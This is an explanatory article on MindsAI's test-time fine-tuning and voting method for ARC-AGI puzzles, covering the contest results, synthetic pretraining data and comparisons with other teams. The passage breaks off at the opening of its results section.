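# MindsAI's test-time fine-tuning method for ARC-AGI tasks

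## The ARC contests and MindsAI's entries

MindsAI is a small research team that works on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles that people solve easily but AI systems failed for years. The team trained a language model on many artificial puzzles, then trained it further during the test on the examples that came with each new puzzle. The team calls this second step test-time fine-tuning, or TTFT. The organisers of the ARC Prize, the yearly contest on the benchmark, credit MindsAI with pioneering the technique on ARC-AGI in 2023. In the 2024 contest, the team had the highest score on the hidden puzzles. Others have since won with the same idea. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) attribute the top prize-winning scores of both 2024 and 2025 to training at test time. The fullest published account of the method is *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, by MindsAI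 members Cole and Osman (2025).

### What an ARC task looks like

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019, along with a new definition of general intelligence as the efficient acquisition of new skills. A test of intelligence in this sense has to consist of problems that nobody can prepare for. The original corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1.

Each ARC-AGI task has at least two demonstration pairs (an input grid with its correct output grid), typically three, and one or more test inputs for which the solver has to supply the output. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, shown to people as colours.

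In an easy task that Cole and Osman use as their example, every red cell gains four yellow cells at its corners, every blue cell gains four orange cells at its sides, and cyan and magenta cells stay as they are. A small pair that follows this rule might look like this, with initials for the colours and dots for empty cells:

```
Input              Output
. . . . . . .      Y . Y . . . .
. R . . . . .      . R . . . . .
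. . . . . . .      Y . Y . O . .
. . . . B . .      . . . O B O .
. . . . . . .      . . . . O . .
```

The solver has to work out the rule by comparing the pairs, then apply it to a test input where the coloured cells are in different places. It may submit two answers for each test input, and an answer counts only if every cell is right, even on a full-sized grid of 900 cells.

The tasks require only concepts that children have by about age four, such as what an object is or how to count, and no language or facts about the world. Two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task.

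Contest scores come from 100 of these hidden tasks, which make up the private evaluation set. Another 400 training tasks and 400 evaluation tasks are public. Cole and Osman describe the private tasks as harder than the public ones, and the organisers also suspect that the sets differ in difficulty, so a score on public tasks is a poor guide to a contest score. The 2025 contest switched to ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but has more complex tasks. It has 120 private tasks and 120 "semi-private" ones, which the organisers use for the leaderboard while a contest is running.

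### Why program search led until 2023

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training makes many small corrections to the weights, each bringing the network's outputs a little closer to the right answers. Fine-tuning continues this process for a trained network on a narrower set of examples. Ordinarily, all training ends before the network is used, and the weights then stay fixed.

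Frozen networks did badly on ARC. In the first contest, in 2020, no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. The large commercial models of 2024 did better, but still poorly. ARC Prize (2024) lists GPT-4o at 5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

Cole and Osman explain this by comparing ARC with other tests of learning from few examples. In Mini-ImageNet, a popular test, every subtask involves classifying images, so a network that has learned good general features of objects can reuse them and needs to learn very little. ARC offers much less to reuse, because each task has its own rule and a feature that helped elsewhere can lead to a wrong assumption. A network with frozen weights therefore has to work out the new rule within its forward pass, the single run of computation from input to output, and then apply it with every cell correct. This accounts for the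 low scores on puzzles that a child can follow, but it is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that frozen models could differ a good deal from one another.

Program search got around the problem. The 2020 contest drew 913 teams on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and the winner, who competed as Icecuber, reached about 20%. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) briefly describes how the two best programs worked. Their developers wrote a fixed set of grid operations by hand. For each task, the program searched for a sequence of these operations that turned every demonstration input into its output, then ran that sequence on the test input. Contestants then had three guesses per test input, one more than now. A combination of the two best programs reached about 31%, still the best known result in the spring of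 2023. The organisers write in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Icecuber's approach set the dominant style for three years.

The great strength of this approach is that the search can discard any candidate program that fails to reproduce the demonstration pairs. Its weakness is that it cannot solve a task that needs an operation missing from the hand-written library, however long the search runs. Brute force went further on ARC-AGI-1 than the winning score suggests. According to ARC Prize, teams in 2020 solved 49% of the private tasks between them, and all of those teams used some variant of brute-force search. The organisers took this as a flaw in the dataset, and it was one of their reasons for building ARC-AGI-2.

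Program search is a form of induction. The solver finds an explicit program that reproduces the demonstration pairs, then runs it on the test input. In transduction, the solver predicts the output grid directly from the demonstration pairs and the test input.

MindsAI chose transduction. Cole and Osman argue that writing a correct general program is usually harder than producing the one grid that the task asks for, much as a person can solve a puzzle faster than they can write code that solves it. They report that in early trials their model did worse when it wrote code than when it predicted grids directly, though they give no figures. A predicted grid comes with no program to check against the demonstrations, so the team chose its answers by a vote among many predictions.

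### The team and its record

Jack Cole is a clinical psychologist who also runs a company that makes brain-training apps, according to the jackcole profile on OpenAI's developer forum. Cole worked with Mohamed Osman on the 2023 entry. Michael Hodel, who had written a generator of new examples for the 400 public training tasks, was on the team for the 2024 contest. MindsAI has since become the core research team of Tufa Labs, an AI lab in Zurich.

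The team's first success came in the 2023 ARCathon, a contest that Lab42, a non-profit AI lab in Davos, ran with Chollet. Cole and Osman report that an early version of their method took first place, but they don't give a score. When the first ARC Prize opened in June 2024, MindsAI held the record on the private set at 33%. In the contest's sixth week, the team scored 41% and became the first to pass 40%, which ARC Prize announced in *Community Newsletter 3*. By the end of August, ARC Prize had congratulated the team on a third record in a row in *Community Newsletter 6* (2024).

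| Year | Contest | Dataset | Hardware | Time limit | MindsAI's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ARCathon | ARC-AGI-1 | – | – | First place, by the team's account |
| 2024 | ARC Prize 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | One P100 GPU | 12 hours (2 hours in the team's paper) | Highest score, 55.5% (58% in the team's paper); no prize |
| 2025 | ARC Prize 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Four L4 GPUs | 12 hours | Third place, 12.64% |

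Sources disagree on MindsAI's 2024 score. The organisers give 55.5%, both in their announcement of the results and in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), their paper on the successor dataset. Cole and Osman give 58% and cite the ARC Prize website. The difference, two and a half tasks out of 100, could reflect a later run or a different version of the leaderboard, but neither side explains it. The organisers' figure is the better one to use for the contest because it appears in their official results alongside the other teams' scores. MindsAI had the highest score on either figure. On the organisers' count, it led the runners-up, the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%, by only two tasks. That is a small margin on a set that had not changed since 2019 and had received around 10,000 submissions by 2024, enough for ARC Prize to warn of some overfitting.

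The second is the time limit. Entrants in 2024 had 12 hours on one P100, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) with 16 gigabytes of memory. Cole and Osman write that their reported results come from 2 hours on the same chip. They cite the pages of both the 2020 and the 2024 contests for this limit, so the 2-hour figure may come from an older set of rules, but this is a guess. Spread evenly over 100 tasks, 12 hours allow a little over seven minutes per task, and 2 hours allow 72 seconds. That time has to cover both the prediction and any training on the task.

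The allowance was small by either measure. In 2024 the organisers kept a second leaderboard for systems that could use large commercial models, with about a thousand times the computing budget of the main contest. The best of these systems scored 53.6% on the semi-private tasks. The main contest used a different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the larger budget gave no obvious advantage.

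MindsAI won no prize money for its 2024 score because prizes went only to teams that published their solutions as open source, and MindsAI chose not to. The ARChitects took the first prize of $25,000 instead. The organisers saw this as part of a wider problem, because several well-funded startups had changed their plans to work on ARC-AGI and a prize that required open code did not suit such teams.

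The decision still limits what outsiders can learn about how the record entry worked. Cole and Osman's paper, published the following year, describes the general method in some detail, but the system whose components they measured is not the one that set the record. They attribute the 2024 score to a version "with more optimizations and extended ARC training" and do not say what the optimisations were. The paper therefore gives the main ingredients of the record entry, but the entry's exact settings and the contribution of each late addition can only be inferred.

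In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, and scores fell across the field. NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won with 24.03%, the ARChitects came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI came third with 12.64% and received $5,000. MindsAI's drop from 55.5% is therefore due more to the new tasks than to the team. Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2026) record in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* that entrants had better hardware than the year before, with four L4 GPUs for 12 hours. They had 240 tasks to attempt in that time, an average of three minutes per task using all four GPUs.

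Some sources give a higher score for the same entry, 15.42%. That figure comes from an earlier leaderboard, where ARC Prize listed "MindsAI @ Tufa Labs" in third place. ARC Prize (2025) repeats it in a blurb, although the table of winners on the same page gives 12.64%. The two scores are probably for different tasks, since the interim leaderboard uses the semi-private set and the final ranking uses the private one, so 12.64% is the final result. This time the team published its code and a write-up. Chollet and colleagues describe the entry as a heavily engineered pipeline in which test-time fine-tuning was still one of the main parts.

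Tufa Labs has since had its greatest success on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the fixed grids with small games whose rules and goals an agent has to discover by playing. The lab won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56% and came second on ARC-AGI-2 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). A different team from the MindsAI trio built the ARC-AGI-3 system. Tim Scarfe interviewed team members Benjamin Crouzier, Jeroen Cottaar, Dries Smit, Stefano Viel and Michal Tesnar in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026). Cole had, however, advised Smit on the lab's winning entry in a 2025 preview contest. The version that led at mid-year, The Duck, ran an open-source Qwen model that played each game by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize's description of it (2026) does not mention test-time fine-tuning.

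## Pretraining on synthetic ARC-like tasks

Before each contest run, when no compute limit applied, MindsAI trained its model on artificial puzzles to make it good at working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The team called this approach dataset-induced meta-learning in the title of a 2023 essay for Lab42. The account below is based on Cole and Osman's 2025 paper.

### How varied data can teach a model to learn

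Meta-learning means training a system to become a better learner. Classical methods do this with two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the model to one task, and the outer loop adjusts the model so that the next adaptation works better. In MAML, a well-known example, the inner loop takes a few ordinary training steps on a task's examples. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the model performs as well as possible after those steps.

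MindsAI's pretraining has no inner loop. Each training example is a whole task: the demonstration pairs and a test input are the question, and the test output is the answer. Training of this kind adjusts the weights to lower

−log p(test output | demonstration pairs, test input),

averaged over all tasks, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct grid. If there are only a few tasks, a model can do well by memorising each rule. With a great many different rules, memorising stops paying, and the model does better by inferring the rule from the pairs in front of it. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the rule from its input while its weights stay fixed.

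Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) showed this change in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random matrix and shuffling the ten labels. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, saw a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next image. When they trained it on few tasks, it memorised them, and more examples did not help. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognise which familiar task it was facing. Examples also helped on new tasks once the network was large enough and had trained on at least 8,192 tasks. It could then learn to classify pictures of clothing after training only on digits, getting 62% right after 99 examples, against 48% for MAML.

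Kirsch and colleagues' results are good evidence that variety in the data can produce a general learner without a special algorithm. They are weaker evidence of how much variety ARC needs, because their tasks were all image classification with 99 examples to learn from, while an ARC task has about three demonstration pairs and requires a whole grid as the answer. Variety also made training harder. Training could plateau for around 35,000 steps before the model began to learn, but keeping the labels unshuffled in part of each batch removed the plateau.

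Cole and Osman also report that a more varied training mix helped their model. Adding language tasks improved its ARC results, and adding coding tasks improved them more. They suggest that code demands closer attention to context, because a paragraph is easier to continue from the middle than a code file is. They give no figures for either effect.

### The model and its input

The 2025 paper uses LongT5, a version of Google's T5 language model that can take in longer texts. Length matters because a task with three pairs of full-sized grids and a full-sized test input contains 6,300 cells. LongT5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that then writes the answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time.

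MindsAI turns each task into a single text. It writes out the grids row by row, with a number for each colour and a space between rows, and joins them with keywords. A tiny task whose rule is to mirror the grid from left to right might look like this:

```
Input text:   solve: train input1 12 00 output1 21 00
              input2 30 04 output2 03 40
              test tinput1 50 67 toutput1
Target text:  05 76
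```

The keywords are the team's own, but the exact layout here is a guess.

Putting everything in one text lets the model compare all the pairs at once. Some older methods for learning from few examples turn each pair into a separate list of numbers and then average the lists. Cole and Osman argue that averaging loses too much information. Suppose a task mirrors red objects horizontally and blue objects vertically, and the test input contains both. The solver has to keep the two rules separate and apply each to the right objects, which is hard with only an average.

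They also wanted the encoder's unmasked attention. Attention lets each token in a transformer draw on information from other tokens, and in an encoder those tokens can come before or after it. Most large language models use only a decoder with masked attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens. In the example above, a masked model would process the grid `12 00` before it reached `21 00`, so its representation of the first grid could not reflect the second. It can still learn the connection between them, because the tokens of the output grid can draw on the input grid.

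Cole and Osman compared their encoder-decoder model with decoder-only models of similar size and found that theirs did substantially better. They could not run the experiments that would separate the effect of unmasked attention from that of the encoder-decoder architecture, but they think attention is the more likely cause. A model with masked attention can still score highly, as NVARC won the 2025 contest with a decoder-only Qwen3 model of up to 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The ARChitects switched in 2025 to a diffusion model, which can attend to the whole text in both directions, and Chollet and colleagues report a substantial improvement over the team's older system. The new system differed in other ways too, so the effect of unmasked attention remains unclear.

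Sources name different models because MindsAI used more than one. The paper's measurements are for Google's LongT5. The contest organisers have described the team's model as a T5 model from Salesforce, which would better fit CodeT5, Salesforce's variant for program code. The record 2024 entry may therefore have used CodeT5, but the paper does not settle this.

The evidence is clearer for the 2025 entry. Cole's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists three CodeT5 models, all updated in November 2025. According to its model card, MindsAI shipped the smallest, *arc-codet5-small*, with its 2025 entry. It has 77 million parameters and went through the same training programme as a 660-million-parameter version. The team kept the whole encoder but removed layers from the decoder because it had seen that small models with shallow decoders trained faster.

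### Where the training tasks came from

Only 800 ARC-AGI-1 tasks are public, far too few for this kind of training, so MindsAI and other teams generated more. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the highest-scoring systems of 2024 and 2025 trained on generated tasks.

Some of MindsAI's generators use domain-specific languages from program search, including the one Icecuber wrote for the 2020 contest. These are small programming languages whose commands are grid operations. A generator picks operations and their settings at random and applies them to grids, which produces a new task with a known solution. MindsAI trained its model to predict both the output grid and the names and settings of the operations, and found that this worked better than training on either target alone. This may be because the names identify the rule directly, whereas an output grid shows only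 the rule's effect on one input.

Other generators aimed at particular habits of thought:

- Cellular automata are grids that change step by step, with each cell's next colour depending on its neighbours. They give the model practice with local rules that produce complicated patterns.
- Repair tasks show a damaged pattern for the model to restore. They teach it to expect symmetry, regular progressions and countable shapes.
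- String tasks use 100 different operations on text, with a few worked examples of each. The team made them harder than typical ARC tasks.
- Translation tasks ask the model to convert simple grids between images, text, English descriptions and code.

The team also used ARC_gym, a framework that controls grid size and how many basic operations each task combines. In early 2024 the team added RE-ARC, Hodel's generator for the 400 public training tasks, which Cole and Osman credit with a further improvement. RE-ARC can produce unlimited examples of the rules in those 400 tasks, but it adds no new rules, unlike the generators that combine operations at random.

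Alongside the puzzles, the mix contained general language and code data, including 196,000 instruction-following examples, 150,000 short stories and 110,000 coding exercises. Cole and Osman do not give a total. A dataset on Cole's Hugging Face page has 72.3 million rows, but it dates from November 2025 and may differ considerably from the 2024 model's training data. For comparison, NVARC trained its 2025 model on 3.26 million augmented samples. MindsAI's pretraining ran on chips that Google provided through a research programme.

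Generated tasks can teach a model harmful biases if their demonstrations fit more than one rule. Suppose a generator makes two-by-two grids with one coloured cell, and in every demonstration the cell moves from the top left to the top right. Either a mirror flip or a quarter turn clockwise would do this. If the generator always uses the flip, the model can score well by favouring flips whenever the demonstrations are ambiguous, and this preference will mislead it on a later task whose rule is a turn. Adding a pair in which a cell moves from the bottom left to the bottom right would rule out the turn, which would send that cell to the top left. MindsAI gave its generated tasks more information than they needed so that the model would learn to look for the answer in the demonstrations.

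### Predicting grids or writing programs

MindsAI chose to predict grids after its own early trials. Li, Hu and colleagues ran a much better controlled comparison in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). They wrote Python solutions for 100 public training tasks by hand and had a language model recombine them into 100,000 new problems. They then trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these problems, one to write a Python program for each problem (induction) and the other to write the output grid (transduction).

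On the 400 public evaluation tasks, neither copy was much better overall, but each usually failed the tasks that the other solved. The pattern held when Li and colleagues retrained the models from different random starting points, so it was not due to chance in training. Programs did better at counting and at combining several operations, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Li and colleagues present their results as contradicting MindsAI's case for transduction.

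They do contradict it as a general claim. With more data and a larger budget, induction solved 38% of the evaluation tasks. Transduction solved 43% with test-time training and a scheme for ranking its answers. A combination of the two solved 56.75%, using a program's answer when that program reproduced the demonstrations and the grid predicted by transduction otherwise. About 9% of the programs that reproduced the demonstrations still gave a wrong test output.

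Under the contest's limits, however, the results support MindsAI's choice. The induction score of 38% took 20,000 attempted programs per task, too much computation for the contest machine. When Li and colleagues reduced their system to fit, transduction scored 18% on the private set and induction only 4%. Combining them scored 19%, one point more than transduction alone. This comparison left out test-time training, the part of MindsAI's method meant to help transduction most. Induction may well be worthwhile for a team with plenty of computing power, but MindsAI had one small GPU.

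### Preparing for a test that should resist preparation

Chollet designed ARC so that nobody could prepare for its tasks, but MindsAI pretrained its model on a very large set of synthetic tasks that resemble them. One objection is that a high score therefore measures this pretraining more than the ability to handle something new.

The organisers, Chollet and colleagues, make a version of this argument in *ARC-AGI-3*. They write that a model no longer needs to memorise particular tasks to gain an unfair advantage. If the private tasks resemble the public ones closely enough, a developer can train a model on millions of similar generated tasks, and the private tasks will then resemble something the model has already seen. This would reduce or even remove the need to adapt during the test. The organisers believe that this has happened with large commercial reasoning models. They cite as evidence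 that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour numbering in its reasoning although their prompt had not mentioned it. They concede that they cannot tell how much such familiarity raises scores. They did not aim the argument at MindsAI, but it applies to any system trained on generated ARC tasks.

Cole and Osman reply that the space of possible rules is far too large for pretraining to leak memorised solutions. They argue that the model instead gains priors, meaning expectations that it applies to every task. Some are the basic concepts that Chollet allows, such as objects and counting. Others are subtler, such as a bias towards simple rules, a tendency to check a hypothesis against every pair, and even the expectation that grids come in pairs. Program search needs the same priors, but a programmer supplies them by hand.

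Li and colleagues defend their synthetic data similarly. They regard the 160 hand-written solutions behind their larger datasets as the real training data, and the 400,000 generated problems as a way of learning from them. They acknowledge that this uses few human examples but a lot of computation.

The team's reply is convincing on memorisation, because the hidden tasks were not available to copy. Some preparation is also clearly legitimate, since Chollet and colleagues say that the public training tasks exist to teach the necessary concepts. The reply is weaker against the organisers' argument, because a model can benefit from training on tasks similar to the hidden ones. To answer that argument, the team would have to show how its accuracy changes as tasks become less like the generated ones, and it has not published such a test. The scale of the training also matters if intelligence means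 learning new skills efficiently, as Chollet proposes, because people need far fewer than millions of practice puzzles.

MindsAI's generated tasks probably did not come close to covering the hidden ones. If they had, further training on each new task during the test would have improved the pretrained model only a little, but it improved the model a great deal.

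## Fine-tuning and voting on each test task

In each new contest task, the demonstration pairs are the pretrained model's only evidence of the rule. The pairs include correct outputs, so MindsAI could also train the model on them before it predicted any answers.

Training at test time predates its use on ARC. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), by Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann of the ARChitects, traces it to a 2020 paper by Yu Sun and colleagues.

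### The procedure

The steps below are a reconstruction from Cole and Osman's description, which leaves some details open.

1. Take one demonstration pair out of the task. Its input becomes a practice test input and its output becomes the answer. The remaining pairs serve as the demonstrations.
2. Make many versions of this practice task by rotating or flipping the grids, permuting the colours and reordering the demonstrations. Repeat with other pairs held out.
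3. Train the model briefly on these versions.
4. Restore the full set of demonstration pairs, add the real test input, and make rotated and flipped versions of the whole task.
5. Have the updated model predict an output grid for each version.
6. Reverse the rotation or flip in each prediction.
7. Count how often each grid occurs and submit the two most frequent.

The first three steps are test-time fine-tuning. The team calls the other four AIRV, for Augment, Inference, Reverse-augmentation and Vote.

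Cole and Osman give no formula for the training, but their description implies one. Write the demonstration pairs as (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), let D₋ⱼ stand for all the pairs except pair j, and let a stand for one combination of changes to the practice task. Training then adjusts the weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Σⱼ Σₐ log p_θ(a(yⱼ) | a(D₋ⱼ), a(xⱼ)).

In words, for every augmented version of the task, the model should give as much probability as possible to each held-out output, given the other pairs and the held-out input. This is the pretraining objective applied to a single task. The full sum has far too many terms to compute, so the model would train on a random sample of them.

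### What the model practises

A task with three demonstration pairs can be turned into 3 × 8 × 2 = 48 versions, using three choices of pair to hold out, eight combinations of rotation and flip (including no change) and two orders for the remaining pairs. Permuting the ten colours multiplies this by up to 10! = 3,628,800, for a total of about 174 million. Many of these versions are identical, because swapping two colours that don't appear in the task changes nothing. A task with four colours has 5,040 distinct colourings.

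All these versions come from the same three pairs, so they add no new observations of the rule, but they make it hard for the model to succeed by memorising three outputs.

An augmentation can also change the rule. Here is a pair whose rule is to mirror the grid from left to right, before and after a quarter turn clockwise:

```
Original pair            After a quarter turn
Input     Output         Input     Output
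1 2       2 1            3 1       4 2
3 4       4 3            4 2       3 1
```

The turned pair follows a top-bottom mirror rule. Of the eight rotations and flips, four keep the left-right rule and four produce the top-bottom one, so the model practises both equally often. It can learn from all the versions that the answer is some mirror image of the input, but it can't do well by always flipping left to right, so it has to check the demonstrations for the direction.

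### Why the team updates the weights

The pretrained model can already infer rules from its input while its weights stay fixed. Cole and Osman argue that this often isn't enough, partly because a model can misread a task at the start and then be unable to recover.

In Cole and Osman's example, the correct answer is the colour of the one line that does not cross any other. A solver might instead choose the thinnest line, because that rule happens to fit the first few pairs. It has then processed all the grids with thickness in mind and may have ignored the crossings. They call this a wrong framing and think only a fresh pass over the grids can correct it. Fine-tuning allows this because a wrong practice answer changes the weights, and the updated model then rereads the whole task.

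This works only if the demonstrations expose the mistake. If the thinnest line is also the uncrossed one in every pair, the practice answers are all correct and training reinforces the wrong rule. The explanation is plausible, but the team's published scores do not separate the effect of correcting misreadings from other benefits of fine-tuning.

The team's other reason is precision. A model may find the right rule and still get a cell or two wrong, which Cole and Osman attribute to its limited depth or capacity. Every cell has to be right, so a model that got each cell right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 900-cell grid only 41% of the time. At 99.99% per cell, it would succeed 91% of the time. Practising one task's rule could plausibly produce this kind of improvement even if the model already understood the rule.

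### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

MindsAI used full fine-tuning, which updates every weight in the model. Many other teams use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If a layer's weights form a matrix W, LoRA replaces it with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds a million weights. At rank 32, B is 1,000 by 32 and A is 32 by 1,000, so LoRA trains only 64,000 numbers.

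Cole and Osman chose full updates for simplicity and reliability. They reason that ordinary training is known to produce new abstractions in a network, and that ARC requires new abstractions during the test. They accept that lighter methods may also be powerful enough, but they report no comparison.

The ARChitects needed a more economical method because their main model had 8 billion parameters. Franzen and colleagues published their settings in detail, whereas MindsAI's paper leaves most of its own out:

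| Setting | Cole and Osman | Franzen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | All | LoRA additions of rank 32 |
| Learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) | Not given | 0.0001 for the LoRA additions, 0.00001 for the token embeddings |
| Training steps per task | Not given | 64 |
| Examples per step | Not given | 1 |
| Training time per task | Not given | 12 seconds (3-billion-parameter model) or 51 seconds (8-billion) on an RTX 4090 |
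| Versions used for prediction | Not given | 16 |
| Search for answers | Beam search, width not given | Depth-first search |
| Choice of answers | Vote | Product of probabilities |

The ARChitects' text gives 64 steps, while their list of settings gives 64 epochs (passes through the training data). The two agree if each pass consists of a single version of the task. Franzen and colleagues also found that changing the training settings had only marginal effects. MindsAI's many missing values may therefore matter less than they appear to, though a result for LoRA on a different kind of model is only a rough guide.

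The two teams also build their practice examples differently. MindsAI's model predicts one held-out output from all the other pairs. The ARChitects' model reads the pairs in order and learns to predict every output after the first, so a three-pair task yields two practice answers in one pass. The model has only one earlier pair to work from when it predicts the second output, which is harder than any exercise in MindsAI's version.

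Teams also have to decide whether to restore the pretrained weights before each task. Cole and Osman describe adapting the model to the current task, which suggests that they did, but they do not say so. Franzen and colleagues restored the weights for each task in their experiments. The ARChitects' 2024 contest entry instead trained on all 100 hidden tasks together, according to Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues. The ARChitects (2025) list the switch to separate training for each task among three changes that briefly took them to the top of the 2025 leaderboard.

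Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues built the system closest to MindsAI's for ARC-AGI-2. It also uses a modified LongT5, with about 200 million parameters, but adapts to each task with low-rank LoRA rather than full fine-tuning. They chose LoRA so that the model could specialise without losing what it had learned. Their system scored 27.08% on the 2025 contest's interim leaderboard, where MindsAI had 15.42%. LoRA was evidently good enough for a strong LongT5 entry, but the scores cannot show that it was better than full fine-tuning, because the systems differed in many other ways, including their training data and the order in which the model read the cells.

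Full fine-tuning is still practical for small models. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), Ronan McGovern fully fine-tuned a tiny network on the demonstration pairs of the test tasks, then chose its answers by majority vote.

### Searching for a good grid

Greedy decoding, the simplest way for the decoder to write a grid, always takes the most probable next token. It can choose a wrong token early, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

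Beam search extends several partial answers at each step, multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each, and keeps only the best few. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The best continuation after A has probability 0.5, for a total of 0.30, while the best one after B has probability 0.9, for a total of 0.36. Greedy decoding picks A because it is more probable and misses the better answer, which a beam search that keeps two candidates would find.

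Cole and Osman expect this to work particularly well on ARC because each test input has one correct output. Once a partial answer contains an error, a well-calibrated model should spread its probability across many possible continuations, so the answer's total probability should fall below that of competing answers. They acknowledge that models sometimes assign high probability to wrong answers.

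Franzen and colleagues measured the benefit of beam search on their 8-billion-parameter model, using 16 augmented versions of each of the 400 public evaluation tasks. With four beams, the correct grid was among the candidates for 79.0% of tasks, compared with 70.8% for greedy decoding. Once the system had to choose two answers, it scored 71.6% with beam search and 67.6% with greedy decoding. Beam search's advantage shrank because it also produced more wrong grids to choose between.

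Their own depth-first search follows one partial answer at a time and abandons it when its total probability drops below a threshold. With a 9% threshold, it also scored 71.6%, but generated candidates in about a quarter of the time and used about half the memory. Part of the speed difference may come from the software, since the library they used for their other experiments did not support beam search.

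### Voting across augmented versions

A single beam search returns a list of different grids, so there are no repeated answers to count. AIRV creates repeats by running the model on the same task in several orientations. Cole and Osman describe using rotations and flips, which give up to eight versions of a task.

Here is an invented tally for eight predictions, after the system has reversed the changes:

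| Predicted grid | Votes | Description |
|---|---:|---|
| A | 3 | Correct grid |
| B | 2 | Correct except for one corner |
| C | 1 | One object in the wrong place |
| D | 1 | Wrong colour |
| E | 1 | One row too few |

The system submits A and B, and the task counts as solved even though five of the eight predictions were wrong. Cole and Osman also mention choosing the grid with the highest confidence instead of the most frequent one, but don't say when they did so.

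Voting works here because correct predictions all match, while wrong ones can differ in many ways. A 100-cell grid has 900 possible one-cell errors (100 cells, each with nine wrong colours), so two predictions with one random error each would rarely match. Suppose the model has an independent 30% chance of being right on each of the eight versions and never makes the same mistake twice. The correct grid then gets at least two votes, and wins, about 74% of the time.

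Real predictions are less independent than that, because they all come from the same model. The solver that looks for the thinnest line could produce the same wrong answer in all eight orientations, because the thinnest line is the same in each, and that answer would then win the vote unanimously. Augmentation can expose mistakes that depend on how a grid is presented, such as when the model recognises a pattern in rows but misses it in columns. It helps much less when the model applies the same wrong rule in every orientation. The second submission helps if some of the predictions follow the correct rule and agree with one another.

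A plain vote can also miss a correct grid that the model produces only once. The ARChitects avoid this by having the model score each candidate s under every augmentation φⱼ and multiplying the results:

score(s) = Πⱼ p(φⱼ(s) | φⱼ(task)).

A grid can win this way even if the model generated it in only one orientation, provided that the model gives it a high enough probability in the others. The product also penalises a candidate heavily for a low probability in any one version. A grid with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 in two versions has a larger sum than one with 0.4 and 0.4, but its product is only 0.009, against 0.16. With the 9% search threshold, choosing by product solved 71.6% of the public evaluation tasks and choosing by sum solved 66.6%. Franzen and colleagues did not include a count of identical predictions in that comparison, so it does not measure how much accuracy MindsAI lost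 by using a vote.

Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues combine a similar score with simple checks. Their system generates about 180 candidates per task and discards those that break regularities in the demonstrations. For instance, if all the demonstration outputs have the same height and width, the answer must have them too. In their internal tests, the filters lowered accuracy by about 1% and left fewer candidates to rank. Program search can check its programs by running them on the demonstrations, and the filters provide some of that checking for a system that predicts grids directly.

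### Changes for ARC-AGI-2

MindsAI's entry in the 2025 contest still used fine-tuning and voting, and extended both. Chollet and colleagues write that it also included augmentation ensembles, tokenizer dropout and new pretraining techniques, but do not define tokenizer dropout.

Tokenizer dropout normally means randomly varying how a system cuts text into tokens. Many tokenizers merge neighbouring characters, so a row such as `0300` might become `030` and `0`, or `0` and `300`. The same colour can then be part of many different tokens, which obscures the grid. Skipping some merges at random shows the model several encodings of the same row and discourages it from relying on one of them. If MindsAI used the term in this sense, tokenizer dropout was a further augmentation that changed the encoding but not the task. It could have been used during training, prediction or both.

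Other teams removed the merges altogether. The ARChitects cut their model's vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64, and Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues cut theirs from 32,128 to 125. In both systems each cell gets its own token.

According to the model cards for MindsAI's 2025 entry, the model writes a grid's length in characters, height, width and colours in order of appearance before writing the grid itself. In *arc-codet5-660m*, the card for the team's main model, a three-by-three ring of 1s around a 0 becomes `11 3 3 10 111 101 111.` The length of 11 counts nine cells and two spaces. Writing the size and colours first may prevent some errors in the shape of the grid. The demonstration outputs in the prompt carry the same prefix.

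The entry also combined several models. The main one was the larger version of CodeT5. The team cut its decoder from 24 layers to 16 after finding that removing encoder layers did more harm. Voting fails when many predictions share the same error, and combining models could help because a second model may make different errors. However, these models had the same origin and much of the same training, so they probably made many of the same errors.

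The second large model had extra training in repairing wrong answers, which MindsAI's *arc codet5 660m scr* calls span-corruption refinement. The team damaged correct grids to imitate wrong answers, then trained the model to write out the correct grid from the damaged one and the task. Having the model repair its own predictions during the contest did not improve results, possibly because the artificial damage looks little like the model's real mistakes, many of which may come from applying a wrong rule consistently. The team kept the exercise only as part of test-time training.

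## What the measurements show and why the method fitted the compute limits

Cole and Osman measured their method on the 100 private tasks by adding its parts in stages. They ran three sizes of LongT5 and got these scores:
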